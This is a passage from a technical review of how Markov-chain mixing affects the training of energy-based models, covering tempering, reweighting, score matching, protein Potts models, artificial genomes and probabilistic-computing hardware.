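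The comparison used four clustered datasets (the digits 0 and 1, human genomes, configurations of an Ising magnet, and artificial points in the shape of Mickey Mouse's head) and one compact dataset of faces. Every run used 2,000 persistent chains with 100 Gibbs steps per update. On the clustered data, models trained from scratch failed to balance the modes. Pretrained models gave each mode about the right share and reached a higher likelihood on held-out data.

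The paper describes the training times with and without pretraining as very similar, but its table shows large increases. Pretraining raised the total from 106 to 266 seconds on the genomes and from 101 to 258 on the digits. The total rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 on the clustered data and by a factor of 26 on the faces, where pretraining hardly helps. Plain training with 200 or 250 steps per update was not tested, but it seems unlikely that it would have kept the modes, since a Gibbs chain on these models needs a million steps or more to balance them. The benefit of pretraining also fades in long training runs, because the chains eventually fall out of equilibrium again.

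### Swapping between saved models

Parallel trajectory tempering, from the same paper, uses the training run itself as the ladder. The program saves the model at a series of points during training and runs one chain on each saved copy. If $E_t$ is the energy of copy $t$ and $D_t(x)=E_t(x)-E_{t-1}(x)$ is its change since the previous copy, neighbouring chains with configurations $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ swap with probability

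$$\min\left(1,\;e^{D_t(x_t)-D_t(x_{t-1})}\right).$$

With $E_t=\beta_tE$, this becomes the ordinary swap rule. The two methods differ in how the modes change along the ladder. During training, a new mode splits off gradually from an old one, so when a chain moves back to an earlier copy, the two modes merge instead of one vanishing. The bottom of the ladder is the pretrained low-rank model, which supplies an independent sample every round. The program saves a new copy whenever the swap rate with the last one would otherwise fall below about 25%.

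Béreux and colleagues counted jumps between clusters for the digits, the genomes and the Ising data. For the same total number of Gibbs steps over all copies, trajectory tempering produced more jumps than Gibbs sampling, two versions of parallel tempering, and stacked tempering, which needs extra RBMs trained one after another. The advantage was largest on the genomes.

The autocorrelation time of the walk between copies gives a rough idea of the speed-up. It was 48 rounds for the genomes and 258 for the digits. They consider 20 autocorrelation times a very safe length for a run, which is 960 rounds for the genomes and about 5,200 for the digits. With 20 saved copies, for example, those runs would take about 19,000 and 103,000 Gibbs steps, compared with their estimate of at least one to ten million for ordinary Gibbs sampling.

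These gains apply to sampling a finished model. The experiment did not use trajectory tempering to compute the gradients, which the paper leaves to future work. Faster sampling cannot restore a mode that training lost, but it reveals that the mode is missing, which short Gibbs runs started from the data would hide. The saved copies also improve the estimate of the likelihood. In tests on RBMs with 20 hidden units, where the exact value is known, estimates along the training path had smaller errors than those along a temperature ladder.

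### Reweighting chains that do not mix

Chains that never change modes can still give the right averages if each chain has the right weight. *Efficient Training of Energy-Based Models Using Jarzynski Equality* (Carbone, Hua and colleagues, 2023) computes these weights using a result from physics about systems driven out of equilibrium. In the simplest form of the method, for a sampler with detailed balance, each parameter update multiplies the weight of a chain at $x$ by $e^{E_{\text{old}}(x)-E_{\text{new}}(x)}$. This factor turns $e^{-E_{\text{old}}(x)}$ into $e^{-E_{\text{new}}(x)}$, so if the weighted chains matched the old model, they now match the new one. Sampling steps that leave the new model's distribution unchanged preserve this match. With infinitely many chains that start as samples from the initial model, the weighted averages are exact for any number of sampling steps per update.

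In the two-mode example with data split 70/30, if half of the chains are in each mode and none ever moves, training lowers the energy of mode A until A is 7/3 times as probable as B. Each chain in A then has 7/3 times the weight of a chain in B, so the weighted share in A is exactly 70% and training stops at the right model. When the chains started at random and ran for ten steps per update, the same problem had no solution unless the barrier changed.

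The correction adds almost no computation, and Carbone and colleagues derived a version for Langevin dynamics that also removes the error from the finite step size. The average weight estimates $Z$, so the likelihood can be tracked during training. On handwritten digits in deliberately unequal proportions, their method recovered the proportions, while contrastive divergence and persistent chains did not.

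Béreux and colleagues tried the method on their RBMs, and on most of the datasets training became very unstable and ended with very poor models. The identity holds for an infinite population, but in a finite one a few chains come to carry most of the weight. If the logarithms of the weights have a standard deviation of 2, then 2,000 chains have an effective sample size of only $2{,}000\times e^{-4}\approx37$. Resampling evens out the weights by copying chains in proportion to their weights and then resetting the weights to 1. But copies of the same chain are not independent until they have mixed, and slow mixing was the original problem. If the chains never switch modes, 100 rounds of simple resampling make the share in an evenly weighted mode drift by about 11 percentage points for 2,000 chains. With 100 chains, a mode that has 1% of the weight disappears in a single round with probability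 0.37, and it cannot reappear unless chains switch modes.

The two sets of experiments are therefore consistent. Reweighting replaces crossings between modes, but the copies still need to mix within each mode, and clustered data make the weights spread faster near each transition. A lower learning rate or more Gibbs steps would slow the damage, but training would take very long.

### Sampling somewhere easier

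A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns Gaussian noise $z$ into data $x=g(z)$ and whose probabilities are easy to compute. In 2022, Nijkamp and colleagues proposed training an energy-based model as a correction to a flow, with probability proportional to the flow's probability times $e^{-C(x)}$. In terms of $z$, this is a Gaussian times $e^{-C(g(z))}$. If $C$ is small, the distribution over $z$ is nearly Gaussian, and a chain that moves in $z$ has few barriers to cross. Béreux and colleagues object that this approach gives up the interpretable energy.

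The flow can instead propose samples that a Metropolis-Hastings test accepts or rejects, which leaves the energy in its original form. This requires training two models together, and the acceptance rate drops as the energy becomes more specialized. One would expect this drop from Brown's theorem on samplers with fixed proposals.

Other samplers do not use a Markov chain. *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation* (2025) uses one that updates all the units in parallel to train RBMs with extra couplings among the visible units, for which block Gibbs sampling is unavailable. It reports better models than conventional training produces.

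### Score matching

Score matching avoids sampling by fitting the slope of the log-probability instead of the probability. The slope, called the score, is $-\nabla E(x)$, which does not involve $Z$. The aim is to make the model's score equal the data's. The data's score is unknown, but integration by parts turns the mean squared difference into a quantity that needs only data points and the model's energy:

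$$J=\left\langle \tfrac12\|\nabla E(x)\|^2-\nabla^2E(x)\right\rangle_{\text{data}},$$

where $\nabla^2$ is the sum of the second derivatives. For the Gaussian energy $\tfrac12ax^2$ and data with variance 4, the loss is $2a^2-a$. Its minimum is at $a=0.25$, the correct answer, which random-start training reached only with long chains.

The score barely depends on how probability is split between well-separated modes. Take two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at $-5$ and 5. Near each centre, the score points towards that centre and is almost the same however the probability is split. Models that split it 70/30 and 50/50 have noticeably different scores only around the midpoint, and about one data point in 800,000 falls within 0.3 of the midpoint. If the data are split 70/30, the loss of the 50/50 model exceeds the optimum by about one millionth.

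Contrastive divergence has a similar weakness. Carbone and colleagues note that it follows the same gradient as score matching in the limit of small noise, when its chains restart from the data very often.

### Slow mixing returns as a need for data

Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, turned this weakness into a theorem. Let $p$ be the data distribution, $q$ the model, and $C_{LS}$ the smallest constant for which

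$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,|\,q)\le 2\,C_{LS}(q)\,\big(J(q)-J(p)\big)$$

holds for every smooth $p$. They prove that this is exactly the log-Sobolev inequality for $q$. In the notation used earlier for Langevin dynamics, $C_{LS}$ is $1/(2\alpha)$, so it is large when sampling is slow. The constant that limits how fast Langevin dynamics forgets its start also limits how much a small score-matching loss guarantees.

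In the example with centres 10 apart, the relative entropy between the 70/30 data and the 50/50 model is 0.082, about 84,000 times the difference in loss. $C_{LS}$ is therefore at least 42,000. The Eyring-Kramers formula gives a relaxation time of about 86,000 time units for Langevin dynamics on the 50/50 model, or 86 million steps of size 0.001. Both $C_{LS}$ and the relaxation time are large because the region between the modes is nearly empty.

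With a finite dataset, Koehler and colleagues bound the expected relative entropy between the data distribution and the fitted model by $4\,C_{LS}\,\mathcal R_n$, where $C_{LS}$ is the worst log-Sobolev constant in the model family and $\mathcal R_n$ measures how easily the family can fit noise in $n$ data points. Because $\mathcal R_n$ typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, keeping the same guarantee when $C_{LS}$ doubles requires four times as much data.

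An upper bound could be pessimistic, so a lower bound on the loss matters more. For exponential families with rich enough statistics, they prove that score matching is less efficient than maximum likelihood by at least a factor that grows with the isoperimetric constant. This constant is large when a region that holds much of the probability has little probability near its boundary, as a mode does. In the example, maximum likelihood can estimate the weight of a mode to within about 1.4 percentage points from 1,000 data points, because it can in effect count the points on each side. Score matching has to learn the weight from points near the midpoint, and the chance that even one of the 1,000 lies within 0.3 of it is about 0.1%.

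A similar argument applies to discrete models. Pseudolikelihood trains a Boltzmann machine by predicting each unit from all the others, with no chain. Koehler and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for it using an inequality that implies fast mixing for the Gibbs sampler, which redraws one unit at a time. So a practitioner who avoids the chain because it mixes slowly may choose a method that is unreliable on the same models.

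The constant needs to cover only the distributions in the model family, so it can be moderate if the family is restricted to distributions that do not differ from each other mainly in the weights of their modes. Families of flexible neural networks do not meet this condition.

### Losses proposed in 2026

Diffusion models add noise to the data at many levels and learn the score at each. With enough noise the modes merge and the score depends on their weights, so these models can generate the modes in good proportions. But an energy for the clean data, learned from scores alone, can still give the modes the wrong weights, because nothing forces it to be consistent with the energies at the noisier levels.

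*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) links the noise levels by training the energies to classify samples by level. For a point $y$, the predicted probability of level $i$ is $p_i(y)/\sum_jp_j(y)$. Suppose clean data and pure noise have equal density at the centre of mode A when A has half of the weight. The classifier should then give "clean" a probability of 0.5 there. If A has 70% of the weight, the clean density is 1.4 times as high and the probability should be 0.58. This difference appears where data are plentiful, so training needs no samples from the empty region.

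The classification loss alone does not determine the energies, because multiplying all the densities by the same function of $y$ leaves the predictions unchanged. OuYang and colleagues prove that adding the score-matching loss makes the solution unique, and that the estimates converge to it as the amount of data grows.

Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026) study which comparisons can be used to learn an energy in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*. Score matching compares nearby points at one noise level, which fails when the path between two modes crosses an empty region. Comparing noise levels at one point fails when the data lie where the noise distribution has almost no probability. The paper's loss compares pairs that differ in both position and noise level, so a path between modes can go up through the noisy levels and back down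 without leaving well-sampled regions. This resembles the round trip on a tempering ladder, but the samples at each level come from noised data rather than from a Markov chain.

On one-dimensional mixtures of two Gaussians, the combined comparison had almost no error where each of the others failed, and on images and molecules it was competitive with the best density estimators. The theory guarantees consistency but does not establish how much data is enough. Yu and colleagues state that efficiency depends critically on the choice of pairs, and their theory does not cover the practical variant that updates its score estimates during training.

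Both losses train an energy function without running a chain, but sampling from it still requires either MCMC, whose mixing time depends on the modes, or a separate generative model. Both are also designed for continuous data, to which Gaussian noise can be added, so they do not carry over directly to the binary and categorical variables of RBMs and Potts models.

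## Evidence from scientific and engineering use

Many biologists train models of proteins and genomes with Markov chains. They interpret the trained parameters as interactions or use the samples as new sequences. Engineers build chips that use physical noise to draw such samples. A model's success in practice is only weak evidence about the effect of chain length in training, because most projects change the chains together with the data, the model or the training rule. The few comparisons that change fewer things at once are more useful.

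### Potts models of protein families

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor form a family. Biologists align their sequences in a table with one row per protein and one column per position, where each entry is one of 20 amino acids or a gap. A Potts model gives a sequence $s$ of length $L$ the probability

$$P(s)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(s_i)+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}(s_i,s_j)\Big).$$

The field $h_i(a)$ favours amino acid $a$ at position $i$, and the coupling $J_{ij}(a,b)$ favours the pair $a,b$ at positions $i$ and $j$. The distribution defined by these fields and couplings has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same one- and two-position frequencies. *adabmDCA* (Muntoni, Pagnani and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that fits it. Each update changes $J_{ij}(a,b)$ in proportion to the frequency of the pair in the data minus its frequency in the samples. A protein with 100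 positions has about 2.2 million couplings.

The couplings can identify which positions touch in the folded protein better than correlations can. When two positions touch, a mutation at one may need a compensating mutation at the other, so the two columns vary together. But correlations also arise indirectly. Suppose positions 1 and 2 touch, positions 2 and 3 touch, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. With two equally common amino acids per position and no other influences, positions 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.64 without touching. A touching pair elsewhere with a correlation of 0.5 would rank below them. In the fitted model, the coupling between 1 and 3 is zero because the other two couplings already account for their correlation.

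The program ranks the pairs by the square root of the sum of the squares of each pair's 441 couplings, with a correction for positions that score highly with every other position. Muntoni and colleagues then compare the top pairs with distances in known structures, leaving out pairs whose positions are close along the chain.

### Chain lengths that adapt to the model

The program runs many chains and takes several sequences from each, separated by a waiting time that it adjusts during training. It measures the similarity of two sequences by their overlap, the number of positions at which they have the same amino acid. At each update it computes the average overlap separately for pairs from different chains, pairs one waiting time apart in the same chain, and pairs two waiting times apart in the same chain.

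If a chain's current state no longer depends on its earlier state, its own sequences are no more alike than sequences from different chains. The program doubles the waiting time when the overlap between sequences two waiting times apart in the same chain differs from the overlap between chains by more than five standard errors. It shortens the waiting time when the overlap between sequences one waiting time apart already agrees with the overlap between chains. It also discards the first two waiting times of every run.

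The resulting run lasts several autocorrelation times, and the number depends on the noise. Suppose the excess overlap within a chain starts at 70% of the positions and decays exponentially, and the test can detect differences down to 1%. The excess becomes undetectable after $\ln 70\approx4.2$ autocorrelation times, so the program settles on a waiting time of at least 2.1 autocorrelation times. Muntoni and colleagues warn that chains started from random sequences may take longer to reach equilibrium than to decorrelate, although they expect this to be rare.

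For the small Kunitz protein domain and an RNA family, the waiting time mostly rose early in training and then levelled off. Sampling the finished models with much longer chains did not change the fit to the data. The models predicted contacts about as well as established programs did.

### A protein family that mixes too slowly

The same procedure was barely practical for beta-lactamase, a family of enzymes that break down penicillin and related antibiotics, because the waiting time kept growing during training. Muntoni and colleagues therefore fixed it at 25 sweeps, where a sweep is one attempted change per position, and used 1,000 persistent chains. The overlaps within chains rose during training, so the chains were clearly far from producing independent samples.

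The model nevertheless matched the data's pair frequencies about as well as the models trained at equilibrium. Reproducing that match by sampling from the finished model required a waiting time of about 100,000 sweeps, 4,000 times the one used in training. So the model's equilibrium distribution was approximately right, although no chain had come close to exploring it within one update. One would hope for this result from persistent chains when the parameters change slowly.

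When they instead started the chains from random sequences at every update, the model fit well only if the sampling run was about as long as the runs used in training. Decelle and colleagues found the same memory effect in RBMs. This comparison is stronger evidence than the success of the finished model, because it changes only the start of the chains and keeps the data and the model family the same.

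The contact predictions are much less informative about the chains, because contact prediction only ranks pairs. A training error that made every coupling 20% too strong would leave the ranking unchanged. The beta-lactamase model predicted contacts about as well as a pseudolikelihood method, which uses no chain, and better than another Boltzmann-machine program, whose sampling was inadequate for the long autocorrelation time.

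That error would also matter when biologists use the energy to predict the effect of mutations. A mutation that raises the true energy by 5 makes the sequence about 150 times less probable, but with parameters 20% too strong it would appear to make the sequence about 400 times less probable. Short chains can also create interactions that don't exist, which in a protein would be false contacts. Seoane's lecture slides, *On the effect of MCMC in the training of EBMs*, show that an RBM trained out of equilibrium implied more interactions than the true model had.

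### Testing artificial genomes

Artificial genomes could let researchers share data without exposing the people who donated it. Yelmen, Decelle and colleagues (*Creating artificial human genomes using generative neural networks*, 2021) trained an RBM and a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 5,008 sequences from 2,504 people. Each sequence recorded which of two variants the person carried at each of 805 positions. They compared the generated and real sequences by projecting both onto the first two principal components and by examining the distribution of differences between pairs of sequences. Each number in the table is a Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the points of one distribution must move to match the other.

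| Sequences compared with the real ones | Distance on principal components | Distance for pairwise differences |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.006 | 3.2 |
| RBM | 0.006 | 6.2 |
| Real sequences kept out of training | 0.010 | 5.1 |
| Markov chain model | 0.124 | 37.9 |
| Independent positions | 0.240 | 42.2 |

The GAN and the RBM reproduced the African, European and Asian clusters, which the two simple models missed. On these measures, the RBM's sequences were about as close to the real sequences as other real sequences were.

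They then trained on 10,000 neighbouring positions in the genomes of 1,000 Estonians and ran more demanding tests:

- **Correlations between positions.** The RBM reproduced the pattern of correlations along the genome, although they were weaker than in the real data.
- **Missing data.** Geneticists fill in unmeasured positions by comparing a genome with a reference panel. Adding the RBM's sequences to a public panel improved the average quality score by 1.3%, while adding real Estonian genomes improved it by 6.9%.
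- **Privacy.** The score is near zero if the artificial genomes are no closer to the training genomes than to unseen ones. It was 0.027 for the GAN and 0.327 for the RBM.

The RBM's results depended strongly on how the chains started. The distance on the principal components was 0.339 for samples from randomly initialized chains and 0.006 for the main set of samples. A different sampling method reduced the privacy loss to 0.1 with a modest loss in quality. Yelmen and colleagues attribute the privacy loss to overfitting, but part of it probably came from the sampler, since a chain that starts near a training genome and barely moves produces a near copy of it.

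### Why population clusters slow the chains

An RBM with one hidden unit shows how population clusters trap a sampler. The hidden unit selects one of two populations, and each position in the genome then takes its value independently. Suppose the populations are equally common, and at each informative position a variant has a frequency of 70% in one population and 30% in the other. A Gibbs step samples a population given the current genome, then draws a new genome from that population.

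| Informative positions | Average number of steps between changes of population |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22 |
| 100 | 44,000 |
| 200 | 370 million |

One position carries little information about ancestry, but 200 together identify it almost with certainty, so the sampler nearly always picks the population it has just drawn from. The 805 positions in the genome data capture much of the population structure, which makes the data useful for studying ancestry but hard to sample with a Gibbs sampler. Real populations differ less uniformly than in this example, but Béreux and colleagues saw the same trapping on real genome data.

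The RBMs in *Deep convolutional and conditional neural networks for large-scale genomic data generation* (Yelmen, Decelle and colleagues, 2023) no longer need chains that mix. Yelmen and colleagues train them with chains started at random, using 200 steps for a dataset of 10,000 positions and 100 for one of 65,535, and generate sequences with the same procedure. They report that the number of steps mostly did not affect the qualitative results.

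For the longer sequences, the researchers trained about a dozen RBMs, each with 1,000 hidden units. Each RBM after the first generates 5,000 positions conditioned on the previous 5,000. This should also make sampling easier, because the given positions already reveal most of the person's ancestry, so the chain no longer has to move between populations.

The 2023 models therefore differ from the 2021 RBM in where their chains start, how many steps they run and, for long sequences, how the models are structured. Yelmen and colleagues also chose the number of hidden units and the length of training afterwards, by comparing generated and real sequences. That is a reasonable way to get a good generator, but the quality of its sequences doesn't show how much the chains contributed.

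### Chips that sample with physical noise

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit whose output switches randomly between two values, with a probability that depends on its input. If the input is the weighted sum of the neighbouring outputs, one update of the circuit is one Gibbs update of a Boltzmann machine. A chip can simultaneously update units that are not directly connected to each other, so a sweep takes about as long on a large machine as on a small one.

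Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, who work mostly at the company Extropic, describe the main obstacle as a trade-off between mixing and expressive power. The better a single Boltzmann machine fits clustered data, the longer its chains must be, and every additional sampling step costs energy. Their estimate of the energy needed per generated image is

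$$E=T\,K\,L^2\,E_{\text{cell}},$$

where $T$ is the number of Boltzmann machines used in sequence, $K$ the number of Gibbs steps in each, $L^2$ the number of units and $E_{\text{cell}}$ the energy of one unit's update, about 2 femtojoules. With 8 machines of 70 by 70 units and 250 steps each, this is about 20 nanojoules. One machine of the same size that needed a million steps would use about 10 microjoules, 500 times as much.

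They avoid the trade-off by building the image in stages, as diffusion models do. Each Boltzmann machine receives a noisy image and generates a slightly cleaner one, and an extra energy term keeps the output close to the input. For example, the energy $(x^2-1)^2$ has minima at $-1$ and 1. Adding $0.8\,(x+0.5)^2$, which pulls $x$ toward a noisy value of $-0.5$, leaves only one minimum, near $-0.9$. With more stages, each one removes less noise, so the extra term is stronger and the distribution has fewer modes. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) instead uses a neural network on a graphics processor to propose each denoising move and p-bits to enforce local consistency.

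### Changing the model when the chain is too short

adabmDCA lengthens its chains when the model mixes slowly. Jelinčič and colleagues keep the number of steps fixed and change the model. They add a penalty to the training loss that measures how far the units are from being independent, because a Gibbs sampler mixes almost immediately when they are. After each pass through the data, they measure the autocorrelation of the samples at a lag of $K$ steps, the number used for the gradient. If it is below a target of about 0.03, they reduce the penalty by a fraction such as 20%, and if it is above the target and rising, they increase the penalty by the same fraction.

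The penalty deliberately biases the model. For a Boltzmann machine whose means match the data, training with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ stops when the model's covariances equal the data's divided by $1+\lambda$. In an example run the strengths were around 0.01, which makes the covariances about 1% too small. This error is known and fairly small, whereas the error from chains that have stopped mixing can be large and is hard to measure.

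One study compared three ways of training on binary images of clothing. With a single Boltzmann machine, image quality and autocorrelation rose together at first, but then the autocorrelation became too high, and quality levelled off and fell. Training a sequence of machines remained stable for much longer but eventually failed too. With an adaptive penalty, quality improved throughout training and the autocorrelation stayed low.

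In a separate experiment they trained single machines with the same data and connections but penalties of different strengths. The machines that produced better images had longer autocorrelation times, and with the weakest penalties the autocorrelation decayed too slowly to measure. Of all the work on scientific and engineering use, this experiment comes closest to isolating mixing as the cause. But the penalty changes both the barriers and how closely the model can fit the data, so the experiment shows a trade-off, not what longer chains alone would have achieved.

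Adding hidden units without adding connections could make images worse at a fixed number of steps, and wider models needed more steps.

### What was built and what was simulated

Extropic built and measured only the circuit that produces the random bits, whose output takes about 100 nanoseconds to become roughly independent of its earlier value. It simulated the rest of the device on graphics processors, with at most about 50,000 units. Extropic estimates that the full device would use about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics processor at equal image quality, based on measurements of this circuit and a physical model of the unbuilt parts. The model probably underestimates the energy a complete device would use, though Extropic expects it to be right within an order of magnitude.

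On CIFAR-10 images, the researchers paired the simulated device with a small neural network and matched a GAN with about ten times as many parameters as that network. This comparison excludes the Boltzmann machines' 8 million parameters. According to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, scaling to larger AI workloads is unresolved.

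Other groups have built complete samplers, mostly for simpler tasks. In *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023), Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues connected eight analog circuits on a board and sampled Gaussian distributions, which have a single mode. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (2026) reports a more recent device for continuous variables.

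Jhonsa, Whitehead and colleagues (2025) built a chip with 440 p-bits and trained it with contrastive divergence to compensate for manufacturing differences between its circuits (*A CMOS Probabilistic Computing Chip With in-situ Hardware Aware Learning*). Parameters learned this way suit one particular chip, much as parameters learned with short chains suit a particular number of sampling steps.

*Probabilistic Computers for Neural Quantum States* (2025) used a cluster of programmable digital chips to sample Boltzmann machines that represent the lowest-energy state of up to 6,400 quantum spins. On this hardware, the time for a sweep did not depend on the number of spins, but training still took longer for larger systems because an ordinary processor computed the parameter updates. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) avoids the need for equilibrium by training the noisy dynamics themselves,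 though this has so far been done only in digital simulation.

| Work | Built | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Melanson and colleagues | 8 analog circuits | |
| Jhonsa and colleagues | chip with 440 p-bits | |
| *Probabilistic Computers for Neural Quantum States* | cluster of programmable chips | |
| Jelinčič and colleagues | random-bit circuit | full machine, up to about 50,000 units |
| *Generative thermodynamic computing* | | full machine |

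The largest machine so far is the one in UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*. *Probabilistic Computing Optimization of Complex Spin-Glass Topologies* (2025) points out that the spectral gap and the range of the interactions set the speed of convergence, so a larger machine does not necessarily need more sweeps. Larger machines do slow down once barriers separate the modes, as in the fully connected machine with strong couplings.

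Faster hardware helps only a little against such barriers. Jelinčič and colleagues expect early chips to run 100 to 1,000 times faster than their simulations. Because crossing times grow exponentially with barrier height, a chip 1,000 times faster can cross barriers only about 7 units higher in the same time.
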